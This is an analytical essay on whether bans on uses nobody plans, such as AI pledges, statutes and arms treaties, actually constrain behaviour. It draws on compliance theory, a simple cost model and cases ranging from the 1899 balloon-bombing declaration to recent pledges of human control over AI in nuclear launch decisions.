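# Do bans on AI uses that no firm plans constrain anything?

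## How a ban on something nobody wants could still matter

Rules about AI often forbid things that the companies they cover say they don't intend to do. In 2018 Google promised not to design AI for weapons. A Texas statute in force since January 2026 forbids anyone to build an AI system intended to encourage suicide. Governments made similar rules long before AI. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bars its parties from placing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, where no state had put any.

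Economists call a constraint slack when removing it would change nothing. A spending limit of $100 is slack for a shopper who wants to spend $60. Similarly, a ban is slack if nobody it covers wants to do what it prohibits when it is made. It begins to constrain behavior once one of them wants to. You therefore can't tell whether a ban is slack from its text alone, because that depends on what people want at the time. The same wording may constrain a company that sells drones but not one that sells hospital software, and it may start to constrain the second company within five years.

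Slack bans come in four forms. A pledge is a firm's public statement about its own conduct, and the firm can normally rewrite it. A contract term is a promise to one other party, and the two of them can change it together. A statute covers everyone in a jurisdiction, whether or not they agree to it. A treaty covers the states that join it and usually leaves them a way out. The last three are legally binding, but even a ban that carries a prison sentence is slack if nobody wants to do what it forbids.

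Sceptics regard bans on uses that no firm plans as cheap talk, meaning statements a firm can make and go back on without penalty. The firm gets good press now and drops the promise when it becomes inconvenient. Defenders reply that the best time to give up an option is before anyone wants it. They see such a ban as a precommitment, in which a firm gives up an option now, or makes it harder to take, so that it is less likely to take it later. A ban may also affect the rules that follow it. A weak rule may make a stronger one easier to pass (a stepping-stone effect), or it may reduce demand for the stronger rule or legally block it (a substitution effect). Researchers have run experiments on both effects. Any of these accounts could be true of a given ban, and its text alone seldom shows which.

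### Why full compliance proves nothing

Suppose ten developers pledge not to sell AI for some purpose, and five years later none of them has. All ten might have stayed out of that business anyway, or four might have turned away buyers because of the pledge. Compliance is ten out of ten in either case, so an observer who knows only the compliance rate cannot tell which happened. With a slack ban, this problem exists from the first day, when every firm complies by definition because none plans the banned use.

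Political scientists encountered this problem when studying treaties. States keep most of the treaties they sign, and in the early 1990s a group of scholars concluded from this that international rules can work with little punishment behind them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, agreed that compliance was high but argued that this was because most treaties require only modest departures from what states would have done without them. This is called the selection effect. Parties tend to accept only rules they would have followed anyway, so their compliance makes the rules look influential.

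Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who favours cutting music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals are down by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds about equally few in both districts, and concludes that rehearsals don't improve an orchestra's playing. She has probably missed that the under-rehearsed orchestra switched to easier pieces. The equivalent of difficulty for a treaty is what they call depth, the difference between what the treaty requires and what its members would have done without it. A ban on a use that no firm plans has a depth of zero when it begins.

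The paper found many agreements that were easy to comply with. The 1972 SALT interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at the number that already existed or were under construction. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals required by the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. The paper also models two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent, agree to lower them, and punish cheating by suspending the deal. The threat of a two-period suspension is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, so perfect compliance with an easy rule doesn't predict whether states would comply with a more demanding one.

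The best-known statement of the view under attack is *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), published three years earlier. It belongs to what Downs and his co-authors named the managerial school, which holds that most violations should be managed jointly rather than punished. Chayes and Chayes said outright that nobody can verify the general level of compliance, and gave three reasons for adopting a tendency to comply as a working assumption. Weighing the pros and cons of each decision afresh takes a lot of work, so officials follow an existing rule by default. Negotiating a treaty changes what a government takes its interests to be. Officials also feel obliged to keep agreements. Chayes and Chayes wrote that anyone inside a ministry who argues for outright violation "bears a heavy burden of persuasion".

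Chayes and Chayes can accept that parties sign treaties that suit them. They think a treaty with endemic violations was probably a bad bargain to begin with. They also concede that a treaty can be obeyed and still fail. For example, members of the whaling convention kept within their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high. The closest the 1993 article comes to answering the selection argument in advance is its claim that signing affects later decisions even if it changed nothing at first, since other parties now expect compliance and officials at home have a rule to follow. The selection argument doesn't refute this claim, but it does show that high compliance is no evidence for it.

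Members of the International Monetary Fund that accept Article VIII of its treaty promise, among other things, not to restrict payments abroad for ordinary trade and services. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used data on up to 133 members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76 percent. But among states that went on to sign, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70 to 31 percent in the four years or so before they signed. The Fund encouraged members to sign once they had removed their restrictions. An earlier study by Beth Simmons, which controlled for observable differences between signatories and non-signatories, had estimated the effect of signing at up to 27 percentage points. Von Stein also allowed for unobservable differences, such as a government's commitment to liberal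 economic policy, and concluded that the legal obligation had little power of its own.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. They put von Stein's estimate at 13 points and traced most of the gap between 27 and 13 to modelling choices unrelated to selection. Comparing signatories only with similar non-signatories produced an estimate close to the original 27. The statistical dispute is hard to settle from outside, but their theoretical point, that a treaty can both screen its signatories and constrain them, matters more for slack bans. A government can sign in good faith, meet a temptation it had not foreseen, and then hold back because it has staked its reputation on the promise. Even the low estimate leaves some room for this effect, although most signatories in this case had already given up the forbidden conduct.

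### When the rule changes a decision

That possibility has a simple formal version. Let *g* be what a firm would gain, at some future date, from the forbidden use, after subtracting every cost it would face with no rule in place, such as bad press or engineers who resign. Let *c* be the further cost of breaking the rule or leaving it. Without the rule the firm acts if *g* is above 0. With the rule it acts only if *g* is above *c*. The rule makes a difference only when *g* lands in between:

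*effect of the rule = P(0 < g < c)*

The ban has no effect while *g* is below zero for every firm. Any value it has comes from the possibility that *g* will rise above zero for at least one of them.

Suppose that in five years the firm's gain from the forbidden use, *g*, could be anything from −100 to 60 (in, say, millions of dollars), with every value equally likely. With no rule, the firm would act whenever *g* is above zero, which is 37.5 percent of cases (60/160). Now suppose the firm has made a pledge with an exit cost of 5, meaning it would lose 5 by withdrawing from the pledge or rewriting it. The pledge stops the firm only when *g* is between 0 and 5, or in 3.1 percent of cases (5/160). A statute that makes the forbidden use cost 40 stops the firm in 25 percent of cases (40/160). The firm would still go ahead in the 12.5 percent of cases where *g* exceeds 40.

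| Rule | Cost of breaking or leaving | Firm acts | Prevented | Average cost to the firm of accepting the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 37.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Pledge | 5 | 34.4% | 3.1 points | 1.8 |
| Statute | 40 | 12.5% | 25 points | 10 |

The last column adds the gains the firm forgoes to the penalties it pays, averaged over the whole range. Under the statute, for instance, the firm forgoes an average of 20 in a quarter of all cases and pays a penalty of 40 in an eighth of all cases, for an overall average of 10.

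The same figures show that compliance is a misleading measure of the pledge's effect. The firm stays within the rule 65.6 percent of the time with the pledge and would do so 62.5 percent of the time without it. About 95 percent of its compliance would therefore have happened anyway.

The numbers are invented, and spreading *g* evenly makes weak rules look more effective than they may be. A war or a rival's breakthrough could raise *g* suddenly. If *g* will be either well below zero or exactly 60, a cost of 5 or 40 prevents nothing, while a cost of 61 prevents the forbidden use entirely. The cost *c* may also fall when *g* rises, because whatever makes the use profitable may also make it respectable, so the firm loses less by going back on its word. If *c* drops from 40 to 10 whenever *g* turns positive, the statute in the example prevents 6.25 points instead of 25.

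A firm that wants to escape a rule will either break it or withdraw from it, whichever harms it less, so a pledge that would be humiliating to violate but is easy to edit has a low *c*. The chance of detection also affects *c*, so a fine of 200 that a violator has a one-in-five chance of paying counts as 40. Downs and colleagues describe a case in which regulators raised both the penalty and the chance of detection. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. The regulators then required tankers to install separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see. Ships without the right certificate risked detention in port, which cost about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fines. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the cargo a ship could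 carry.

People who write a rule choose its *c* with some idea of what *g* may become. The same authors suggest that political leaders set trade penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when domestic pressure becomes intense. A slack ban can help reveal whether a firm expects to want what the ban forbids. In this model, a firm that is sure it never will loses nothing by accepting a *c* of 40, or even 4,000, so a firm that insists on a *c* of 5 probably isn't sure.

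### Talk, commitment and what a signature reveals

A promise with a *c* of zero prevents nothing in this model, but it might still inform people. The standard theory of when costless messages carry information goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In that paper, one party has private information and sends a message to another, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium the sender reveals only an interval that contains the truth, and the message can be more informative the closer the two parties' preferences are. For AI, the private information is how likely a developer is to want some use, and the decision is how tightly to regulate it. A developer that wants to seem slightly more harmless than it is can still convey something in vague terms. If every developer wants the regulator to believe the same thing whatever its plans, the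 promise conveys no information.

Farrell and Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) offers two tests for statements about what the speaker will do. A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to the second restaurant," said to a friend who wants to eat together, passes both tests. A firm's public promise that "we will never sell this to the police" tends to fail both, because a firm quietly planning such sales would also like to be believed, and being believed does not make the sales less profitable. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should, but a bare statement of good intentions is still weak evidence of them.

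Precommitment works by changing the speaker's incentives. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the classic example. A buyer values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Saying he won't pay more is useless, because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Going higher would now gain him at most $4,000 and cost him $5,000. In the notation above, *c* exceeds every possible *g*, so it is now true that he won't pay more.

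Schelling also explains how commitments fail, and his explanations fit the forms of a slack ban fairly well. The seller might find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. A contract term has the same weakness, because the supplier and the customer can always agree to amend it. A pledge of reputation works only if outsiders can see both the promise and the outcome, so it can't cover much of what happens inside a classified programme. If the wording is loose, the promisor can interpret it so that nothing it did counts as a breach. A good commitment therefore often restricts something visible and a little arbitrary, such as carrying a weapon, when the real concern is using it.

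Legal enforceability is one way of raising *c*, and Schelling saw that it is worth having even for the party it exposes to lawsuits. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. Lenders and customers will not rely on a promise from a company that nobody can sue.

Suppose that signing brings a firm a benefit worth 4 in goodwill or new customers. The firm in the example accepts the pledge, from which it loses 1.8 on average, and turns down a commitment as strong as the statute, from which it would lose 10 (see the last column of the table). A firm whose *g* will never rise above zero accepts either one. An observer can therefore tell the two firms apart only by whether they sign the strong commitment. But voluntary commitments strong enough to reveal good intentions attract mainly the firms that have them, which are the firms that least need constraining. A statute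 avoids this problem because it applies to firms without their consent, though some of the selection can return at the drafting stage if legislators pick prohibitions that no company will lobby against.

Refusals are harder to interpret. In the simple model, only a party that might want to do the forbidden thing has a reason to refuse. In practice, a party that intends to comply may worry that a court will misread a vague clause, or may object to anyone else having a say over its conduct. Böhmelt and Butkutė (2017), in *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design*, study environmental agreements and note that more legalized treaties can be harder to comply with, and that democratic leaders may expect their own public to punish them for falling short. Such caution is weak evidence that they want to pollute. The Pentagon's 2026 refusal of contract terms that it said it would respect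 can be read either way. A refusal is the strongest evidence that a party may want to do the forbidden thing when the clause is precise, the exceptions are generous and the party can name no lawful activity that the clause would disrupt.

### Effects beyond one firm's temptation

The decision rule considers each firm separately, so it misses the case in which firms don't want a use as long as no other firm has it. Farrell and Rabin discuss a game between two hunters that can be applied to two AI developers. If both hold back from some use, each gets 9. If both go ahead, each gets 7. If only one goes ahead, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Both prefer mutual restraint, so a ban on the use doesn't constrain them as long as each trusts the other. But because a developer that holds back alone gets nothing, each must be at least 87.5 percent confident that the other will hold back before restraint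 is the better bet. A penalty of 2 for going ahead lowers that threshold to 62.5 percent. A penalty too small to stop a firm that is determined to go ahead can therefore still stop one that would do so only out of fear that the other will.

In this game even talk may help. A promise to hold back is self-committing, meaning that a developer does best by keeping it if the other believes it and holds back too. But the promise isn't self-signalling, because a developer that plans to go ahead also does better if the other holds back, and so has reason to make the same promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that such promises are worthless, while Farrell and Rabin suspect that they would help a good deal. If the developers are instead in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by going ahead whatever the other does, talk achieves nothing in theory and only *c* can hold them back.

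A rule can also make rivals react more strongly to a move by turning it into a breach. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the treaty that limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles. If the Soviet Union had built such a defence without a treaty, the United States would have responded with its own system or some other suitable move. Building it in violation of the treaty would have endangered cooperation between the two countries in every area, and for a long time. The treaty therefore changes *c*, even though the hardware is the same.

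The four forms also differ in whom they cover. A pledge covers only the firms that made it, while a statute also covers firms that refused to pledge and start-ups founded later. For some of these firms *g* may already be positive, so a ban may constrain them even if it does not constrain the leading companies. The leading companies may welcome this, since it stops a less scrupulous competitor from taking business that they have turned down. However, Downs and colleagues raise the possibility that agreements with many members tend to be shallow, because a small group that will seldom be tempted to break the rules can accept stricter terms and harsher penalties than a large group can. They did not claim to know how often this trade-off occurs.

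A published rule also helps employees who object to a project. An engineer can point to the rule instead of offering only an opinion, and a manager who wants to go ahead has to explain why it does not apply. Chayes and Chayes found this burden of persuasion in ministries. Their point about routine probably carries over too, since staff who have a rule to follow may never work out *g*. Courts need a text even more than employees do, because a judge cannot enforce a company's general good sense. A judge can enforce a statute or a contract, even against managers who had no part in writing it.

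These effects inside a firm are plausible but very hard to measure, because a project dropped in a meeting leaves little record. They also depend on the ban's wording. Schelling observed that a negotiator who wants to retreat from a commitment looks for a way to reinterpret it so that he doesn't have to admit he is retreating. Employees and courts can resist such a reinterpretation only if the wording is clear.

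Finally, a ban on something no firm plans to do may affect the rules that come after it. Schelling recommended that parties who distrust each other start with small bargains, in which each can show at little risk that it understands the value of keeping its word. Chayes and Chayes likewise defend loose agreements, which critics dismiss as lowest common denominators, as a possible start to more serious work. Downs and his co-authors accept that cooperation may begin this way but doubt that it can continue this way. In world trade and European integration, their best examples of rules that grew steadily deeper, enforcement grew along with the obligations. A record of keeping easy promises would not have been enough. An easy ban could also hinder later rules if a legislature passes it and considers the subject closed, or if it comes with preemption, in which a higher level of government bars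 lower levels from making their own rules.

### Four questions for each case

The arguments so far lead to four questions to ask about any ban of this kind, whether it covers warheads, embryos or chatbots.

1. *Was anyone pursuing the thing when the rule was made?* Budgets, prototypes, patents and sales bids are good evidence here. A firm's statement that it had no such plans is weaker, for the reasons that Farrell and Rabin give. If someone covered by the rule was already pursuing the thing, the ban was never slack, and compliance with it means more.

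2. *Did anyone come to want it?* If nobody did, *g* stayed below zero and the rule had no temptation to stop, however many years of perfect compliance it can boast. It may still have helped to keep the temptation from arising, by reassuring rivals, but that needs evidence of its own. The useful cases are those in which a war, a new market or a cheaper technology made the forbidden thing attractive.

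3. *What did the rule do then?* The party may have held back at a visible sacrifice, broken the rule and paid for it, rewritten the rule, or discovered that the words had always meant something narrower. Holding back counts for most when a similar party outside the rule, facing the same temptation, went ahead. Rewriting a promise at no noticeable cost is the nearest thing to proof that it was cheap talk.

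4. *What rules followed?* Stricter rules may come after a slack ban simply because the problem grew. The case for a stepping-stone effect is better if the later drafters reused the earlier text or institutions, or if opponents gave ground because they had already accepted the principle. Evidence for a substitution effect would be legislators who cited the existing ban as a reason to do no more, or a clause that stopped other governments from going further.

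## Arms agreements against weapons no state planned to field

Governments have often found it easier to renounce a weapon they don't have than to scrap one they do, so arms control has a long record of bans that constrained no existing plans. Three agreements made between 1899 and 1971 banned dropping explosives from balloons, placing nuclear weapons in orbit and fixing them to the ocean floor. Enough time has passed to see whether any state later wanted to do these things. Since 2022, several nuclear powers have also promised to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in 2025 the UN General Assembly asked them to go further.

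### Explosives from balloons, 1899

The Russian government put balloons on the agenda of the first Hague Peace Conference. Armies had used them on a small scale, and people speculated a great deal about what aircraft might do later, according to the background note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons, 1899*. Delegates at first favoured a permanent ban on bombing from balloons, but an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, argued for a temporary one. The balloons of the day could not be steered and dropped their loads more or less at random, so armies lost nothing by giving them up. But a steerable craft might one day strike at the decisive point of a battle and shorten a war, and Crozier did not want to renounce that.

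The conference took his advice. The parties to the Hague Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,1)* agreed not to launch projectiles and explosives from balloons, or by "other new methods of a similar nature", for five years, and only in wars among themselves. The cost of bombing from the air, *c* in the decision rule, would therefore return to zero on a known date. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, gives that date as 4 September 1905.

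One large war fell within the ban's five years. Russia and Japan, both parties to it, fought each other in 1904 and 1905 and used balloons only for observation. They signed their peace treaty the day after the ban expired. Their restraint is poor evidence that the ban worked, because neither side had an aircraft that could bomb effectively.

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the French army had a working airship and Count Zeppelin was flying his in Germany. The delegates drafted a renewal of the ban, to last until the close of a third peace conference (*Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1915). Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan declined to sign it. The United States signed, and so did Britain, which had refused in 1899. Britain deposited its ratification in November 1909 (UK Treaty Series, *International Declaration Prohibiting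 the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons*, 1910). It probably changed its mind because it had no airships to match those of France or Germany and, as an island, had a good deal to lose from air attack.

An Italian airman dropped grenades on Ottoman positions in Libya in 1911. When the First World War began, the 1907 Hague declaration against dropping explosives from the air did not apply even to Britain, which had ratified it, because the other main belligerents had not joined. The declaration was to last until the end of a third peace conference. That conference never met, so on paper the ban has never expired for the few states that ratified it.

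The ban constrained no state's plans in 1899, but interest in the weapon arose within eight years. By then the ban had lapsed, so states that wanted bombers did not have to break it or withdraw from it. It failed as a precommitment because the drafters chose to limit its term. Crozier asked for the limit because he thought the gain from bombing might rise. A permanent ban might have collapsed too, but the powers would have had to withdraw from it publicly.

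The 1907 delegates then adopted a narrower rule, adding the words "by whatever means" to the existing ban on bombarding undefended towns so that it covered attack from the air. Several governments that would not give up aerial bombing altogether accepted this limit on its targets.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967

In Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty (reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Outer Space Treaty*), states promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in Earth orbit, install them on celestial bodies, or station them in space in any other way. The article has large gaps. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* explains that it does not ban sending a nuclear-armed ballistic missile through space to a target. It also does not ban building an orbital weapon and keeping it on the ground.

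The Outer Space Treaty's ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit did not constrain American plans, because officials had already decided that putting bombs there was a bad idea. In 1962 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said that the United States had no programme to put such weapons into orbit. The following year, after the Cuban missile crisis, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging all states to refrain from doing so. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *Outer Space Treaty* says the resolution paved the way for the treaty.

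It is less clear that Moscow had no plans to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which the Outer Space Treaty banned. Since the early 1960s, Soviet engineers had been working on a missile that would send its warhead into low orbit, then brake it so that it fell on its target before circling the Earth once. Such a warhead could approach the United States from the south, where the country had few radars. The Americans called this a fractional orbital bombardment system. Less than a month after the treaty came into force on 10 October 1967, the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union appeared to be testing one.

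The Johnson administration decided that the tests did not violate Article IV. McNamara reasoned that the warhead did not complete an orbit and that the test vehicles carried no nuclear weapons. The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Weapons and Outer Space*, an opinion piece from January 1968, accepted the technical point but called the agreement "already crumbling". An essay in The Space Review, an online space-policy magazine, argues that the administration's decision set a lasting precedent.

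This was the escape by reinterpretation that Schelling described, except that the United States did the reinterpreting, presumably because the White House did not want to declare a new treaty broken within weeks. The Soviet Union fielded the system from 1969 with eighteen launchers. In the SALT II agreement of 1979, the two governments banned systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". The US Senate never approved SALT II, but the Soviet Union had retired the missiles by 1983. This is decent evidence of a stepping-stone effect, because the negotiators extended the 1967 rule to a system it had not stopped, although submarines and better missiles had by then made that system less useful.

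The ambiguity remains for states outside SALT II, and the treaty itself lapsed long ago. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* reports that a Pentagon advisory board met in 2022 to discuss fractional orbital systems under development in Russia and China.

A more direct challenge to Article IV came in February 2024, when the US government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to place in orbit for use against satellites. A nuclear explosion in space can disable satellites over a wide area, as the United States learned from a 1962 test, and armed forces depend on satellites far more now than when the treaty was written. A country with fewer satellites than its rival might gain from such a weapon. The White House said Russia had not deployed it. President Vladimir Putin denied the plan and said Russia opposed putting nuclear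 weapons in space.

In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm Article IV and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the draft. The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, asked why a country that was following the rules would refuse to reaffirm them. The Russian ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, objected that the draft covered only weapons of mass destruction and said the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. Russia and China had proposed an amendment to add that call, but it failed.

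The draft resolution that Russia vetoed did more than reaffirm the Outer Space Treaty. The treaty bans placing a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the draft also discouraged developing one. Russia would have had reason to vote no if it was developing the weapon but meant to keep it on the ground, or if it simply wanted to deny Washington a diplomatic win. Vetoing a draft that only restated Article IV of the treaty would have been much more incriminating.

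If the allegation is right, *g* has risen above zero for one party, and the ban has begun to constrain that party or is about to. Russia can lawfully leave the treaty on one year's notice, but doing so would warn every other space power of what was coming. Putin denied the programme when he could have defended it as a legitimate weapon, so Russia evidently expects some harm from being caught. Only a decision to orbit the weapon, or good evidence of a decision not to, would show how much.

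### Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971

The Seabed Treaty is the purest slack ban of the three. Its parties agree not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone, or to build launchers or storage sites for them there. Neither superpower had much use for such a site. An enemy that finds a missile fixed to the seabed can destroy it whenever it chooses, and crews would struggle to maintain the missile or send it orders. Submarines, which the treaty does not restrict, hid missiles just as well and could move them.

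The negotiations show the selection effect. In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to ban all military use of the seabed. The United States had laid listening devices on the ocean floor to track Soviet submarines, so it refused and offered to ban only weapons of mass destruction. The two governments' joint draft that October followed the American approach. It banned installations that neither government wanted to build and allowed the listening devices that the United States wanted to keep.

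Verification under the treaty is modest. Any party may observe what others do on the seabed beyond the coastal zone, provided it does not interfere. If it still has doubts, it can ask for consultations, then seek cooperation on further steps such as an inspection, and finally take the matter to the Security Council. States without deep-sea equipment may ask another party for help. No party may board or open an installation over its owner's objection. States could easily accept this system because they did not badly want the weapon it covered, though it would be a weak way to police one they did.

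Review conferences for the Seabed Treaty in 1977, 1983 and 1989 found that the parties had kept the ban and that none had needed the complaint procedures. The treaty also commits its members to negotiate further measures against an arms race on the seabed, but no further agreement followed.

Fifty years of perfect compliance is almost no evidence that the treaty would restrain a state that wanted to break it. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that the treaty would hold back every state that came to want seabed missiles or that it would hold back none. Suppose also that there was only a 5 percent chance of any party wanting them during those fifty years. The observer would be certain to see no violations if the treaty works, and would have a 95 percent chance of seeing none if it doesn't. Fifty years without a violation should therefore raise the probability that the treaty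 works from 50 percent to about 51.3 percent (0.5 divided by 0.975).

States outside the treaty provide better evidence. France never joined, and China joined only in 1991. Both built missile submarines, but neither is known to have put nuclear weapons on the seabed. Since they behaved as the members did, the most likely explanation for everyone's restraint is that the weapon was unattractive.

A defender could answer that the treaty kept the idea from becoming attractive by assuring each superpower that the other was not preparing a surprise. That is possible, but to support it, it would help to have a record of planners who seriously considered seabed missiles and dropped them because of the treaty or because it had calmed their fears about a rival. States may also become interested in such weapons later. Russian press reports since the 2010s have described a missile called Skif that would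 wait on the ocean floor. In a United Nations transcript, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), the American delegate complains of a Russian test of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater weapon. Poseidon travels through the water, so the treaty would cover it only if Russia stationed it on the seabed.

Critics regard these treaties as a distraction that let the superpowers claim progress on disarmament while the competition that mattered sped up. Seven weeks after the Seabed Treaty was signed, an American submarine went on patrol with the navy's first missiles whose warheads could each be aimed at a separate target. The treaty did not limit such missiles. In the terms Downs and colleagues use, it had no depth, meaning that it did not require states to change what they would have done anyway. Its success is therefore no reason to expect a treaty that does require change to succeed.

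The case for such treaties is that a ban is easier to agree on before the weapon exists. Once it exists, it has a budget, and a government that gives it up has to overrule its manufacturer and the officers whose careers depend on it. Russia, Germany and France signed the balloon declaration in 1899 without much trouble, but refused to renew it eight years later. Their signing supports the case for setting a norm early, while their refusal shows that such a norm can lapse just when it is needed if its drafters gave it an end date.

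The disagreement is about whether the commitment still has any force once someone wants the weapon, and the Seabed Treaty can't settle that. The Outer Space Treaty gives the defenders some support. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the Soviet Union fielded a system that stopped short of a full orbit. But bombs in orbit would also have been hard to control and less accurate than missiles on land, so the treaty explains only part of this restraint.

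### Human control of nuclear launch decisions

The newest ban of this kind is on letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. TechSpot's *US seeks assurance from China and Russia* reports that in 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, called this an "extremely important norm of responsible behaviour" and invited China and Russia to match it. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024) note in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that this declaration echoes the three Western powers' earlier one.

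The Biden-Xi wording is narrower, though, because it mentions only the decision itself. The 2022 wording covers the actions that inform a decision, which would include analysing radar data and drawing up options for a president. Congress used different wording again in section 1638 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Human in the Loop and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The section states that it is US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring positive human actions in executing the president's decisions. It is law, but it states a policy and sets no penalty for departing from it. It also leaves out the work of informing the president.

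Mexico then proposed a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, computers and radio links through which leaders receive warnings and send orders. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes the American-Chinese and French-British promises in its preamble. It demands human control and oversight of these systems and urges nuclear states to publish doctrines that put the principle into practice. It also asks them to inform other states about these measures voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Like other Assembly resolutions of this kind, it is not legally binding.

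The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| State | Statement on human control | Vote on the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Control of all actions critical to informing and executing the decision (2022) | Against |
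| China | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, with the US) | Abstained |
| Russia | Human control of weapons with AI is "an important constraint" (2024) | Against |
| Pakistan | Endorsed a summit text that repeats most of the 2022 wording (2024) | Abstained |
| India | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" (February 2026, after the vote) | Abstained |
| Israel, North Korea | None on the Arms Control Association's list | Against |

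In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three Western powers after the committee vote, they objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and in the next sentence repeated their promise of human control. According to *Global governance of the AI nuclear nexus*, a commentary by Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani for RSIS, a Singapore research school, Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the subject before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves, and China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan complained that the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems and differences in how nuclear states run those systems.

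These governments' votes don't show that they want machines to launch their missiles. The resolution covers entire command systems, where AI may already do work that no official wants to give up, and it doesn't define "human control and oversight". Even Switzerland, which voted in favour, complained that the text neglected what is specific to human control in the nuclear field. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear powers voted no because even a non-binding text can create expectations. If so, they were trying to stop other states from making it harder for them to go back on a promise they had already made.

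General American hostility to international AI rules may also have played a part. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025, saying that it risked leading to a "global governance regime". That objection was to the broader resolution, not to Mexico's.

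The promise probably doesn't constrain states on the final launch decision, because few leaders would want to hand it to software. The idea has had supporters, though. Soviet designers in the early 1980s considered a system that would retaliate without any human decision. By most accounts, the system they built, Perimeter, left the last step to officers in a bunker. A state that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might become interested in full automation again.

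Governments are already tempted to use AI in the work that leads up to a decision to use nuclear weapons. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of US nuclear forces, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, warns that commanders under pressure may choose from a menu of options that an algorithm has drawn up. A president who picked from such a menu in a few minutes would still meet the literal terms of the Biden-Xi promise. Whether the government would also keep the 2022 promise of human "involvement" in informing the decision depends on what "involvement" means, and the three powers have not agreed on a definition. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace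 Research Institute, finds the same lack of clarity about human control in general.

No government is known to have given up a useful system because of these promises, but they have survived a change of administration in Washington. In May 2026 the Trump administration told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", both for informing the president's decisions and for executing them. That restored the broader scope missing from the Biden-Xi statement and the statute. The administration gave up little by repeating the promise, but doing so makes a later retreat easier for outsiders to notice.

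The evidence that such promises lead to stronger agreements is mixed. Mexico's drafters reused the earlier promises, and the resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. But the states that had accepted the principle made no concessions when asked to spell it out. As of July 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers were not actively discussing how to apply or enforce it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle necessary but insufficient, and wants a formal, ideally binding, commitment from these states and technical talks on automatic barriers to escalation.

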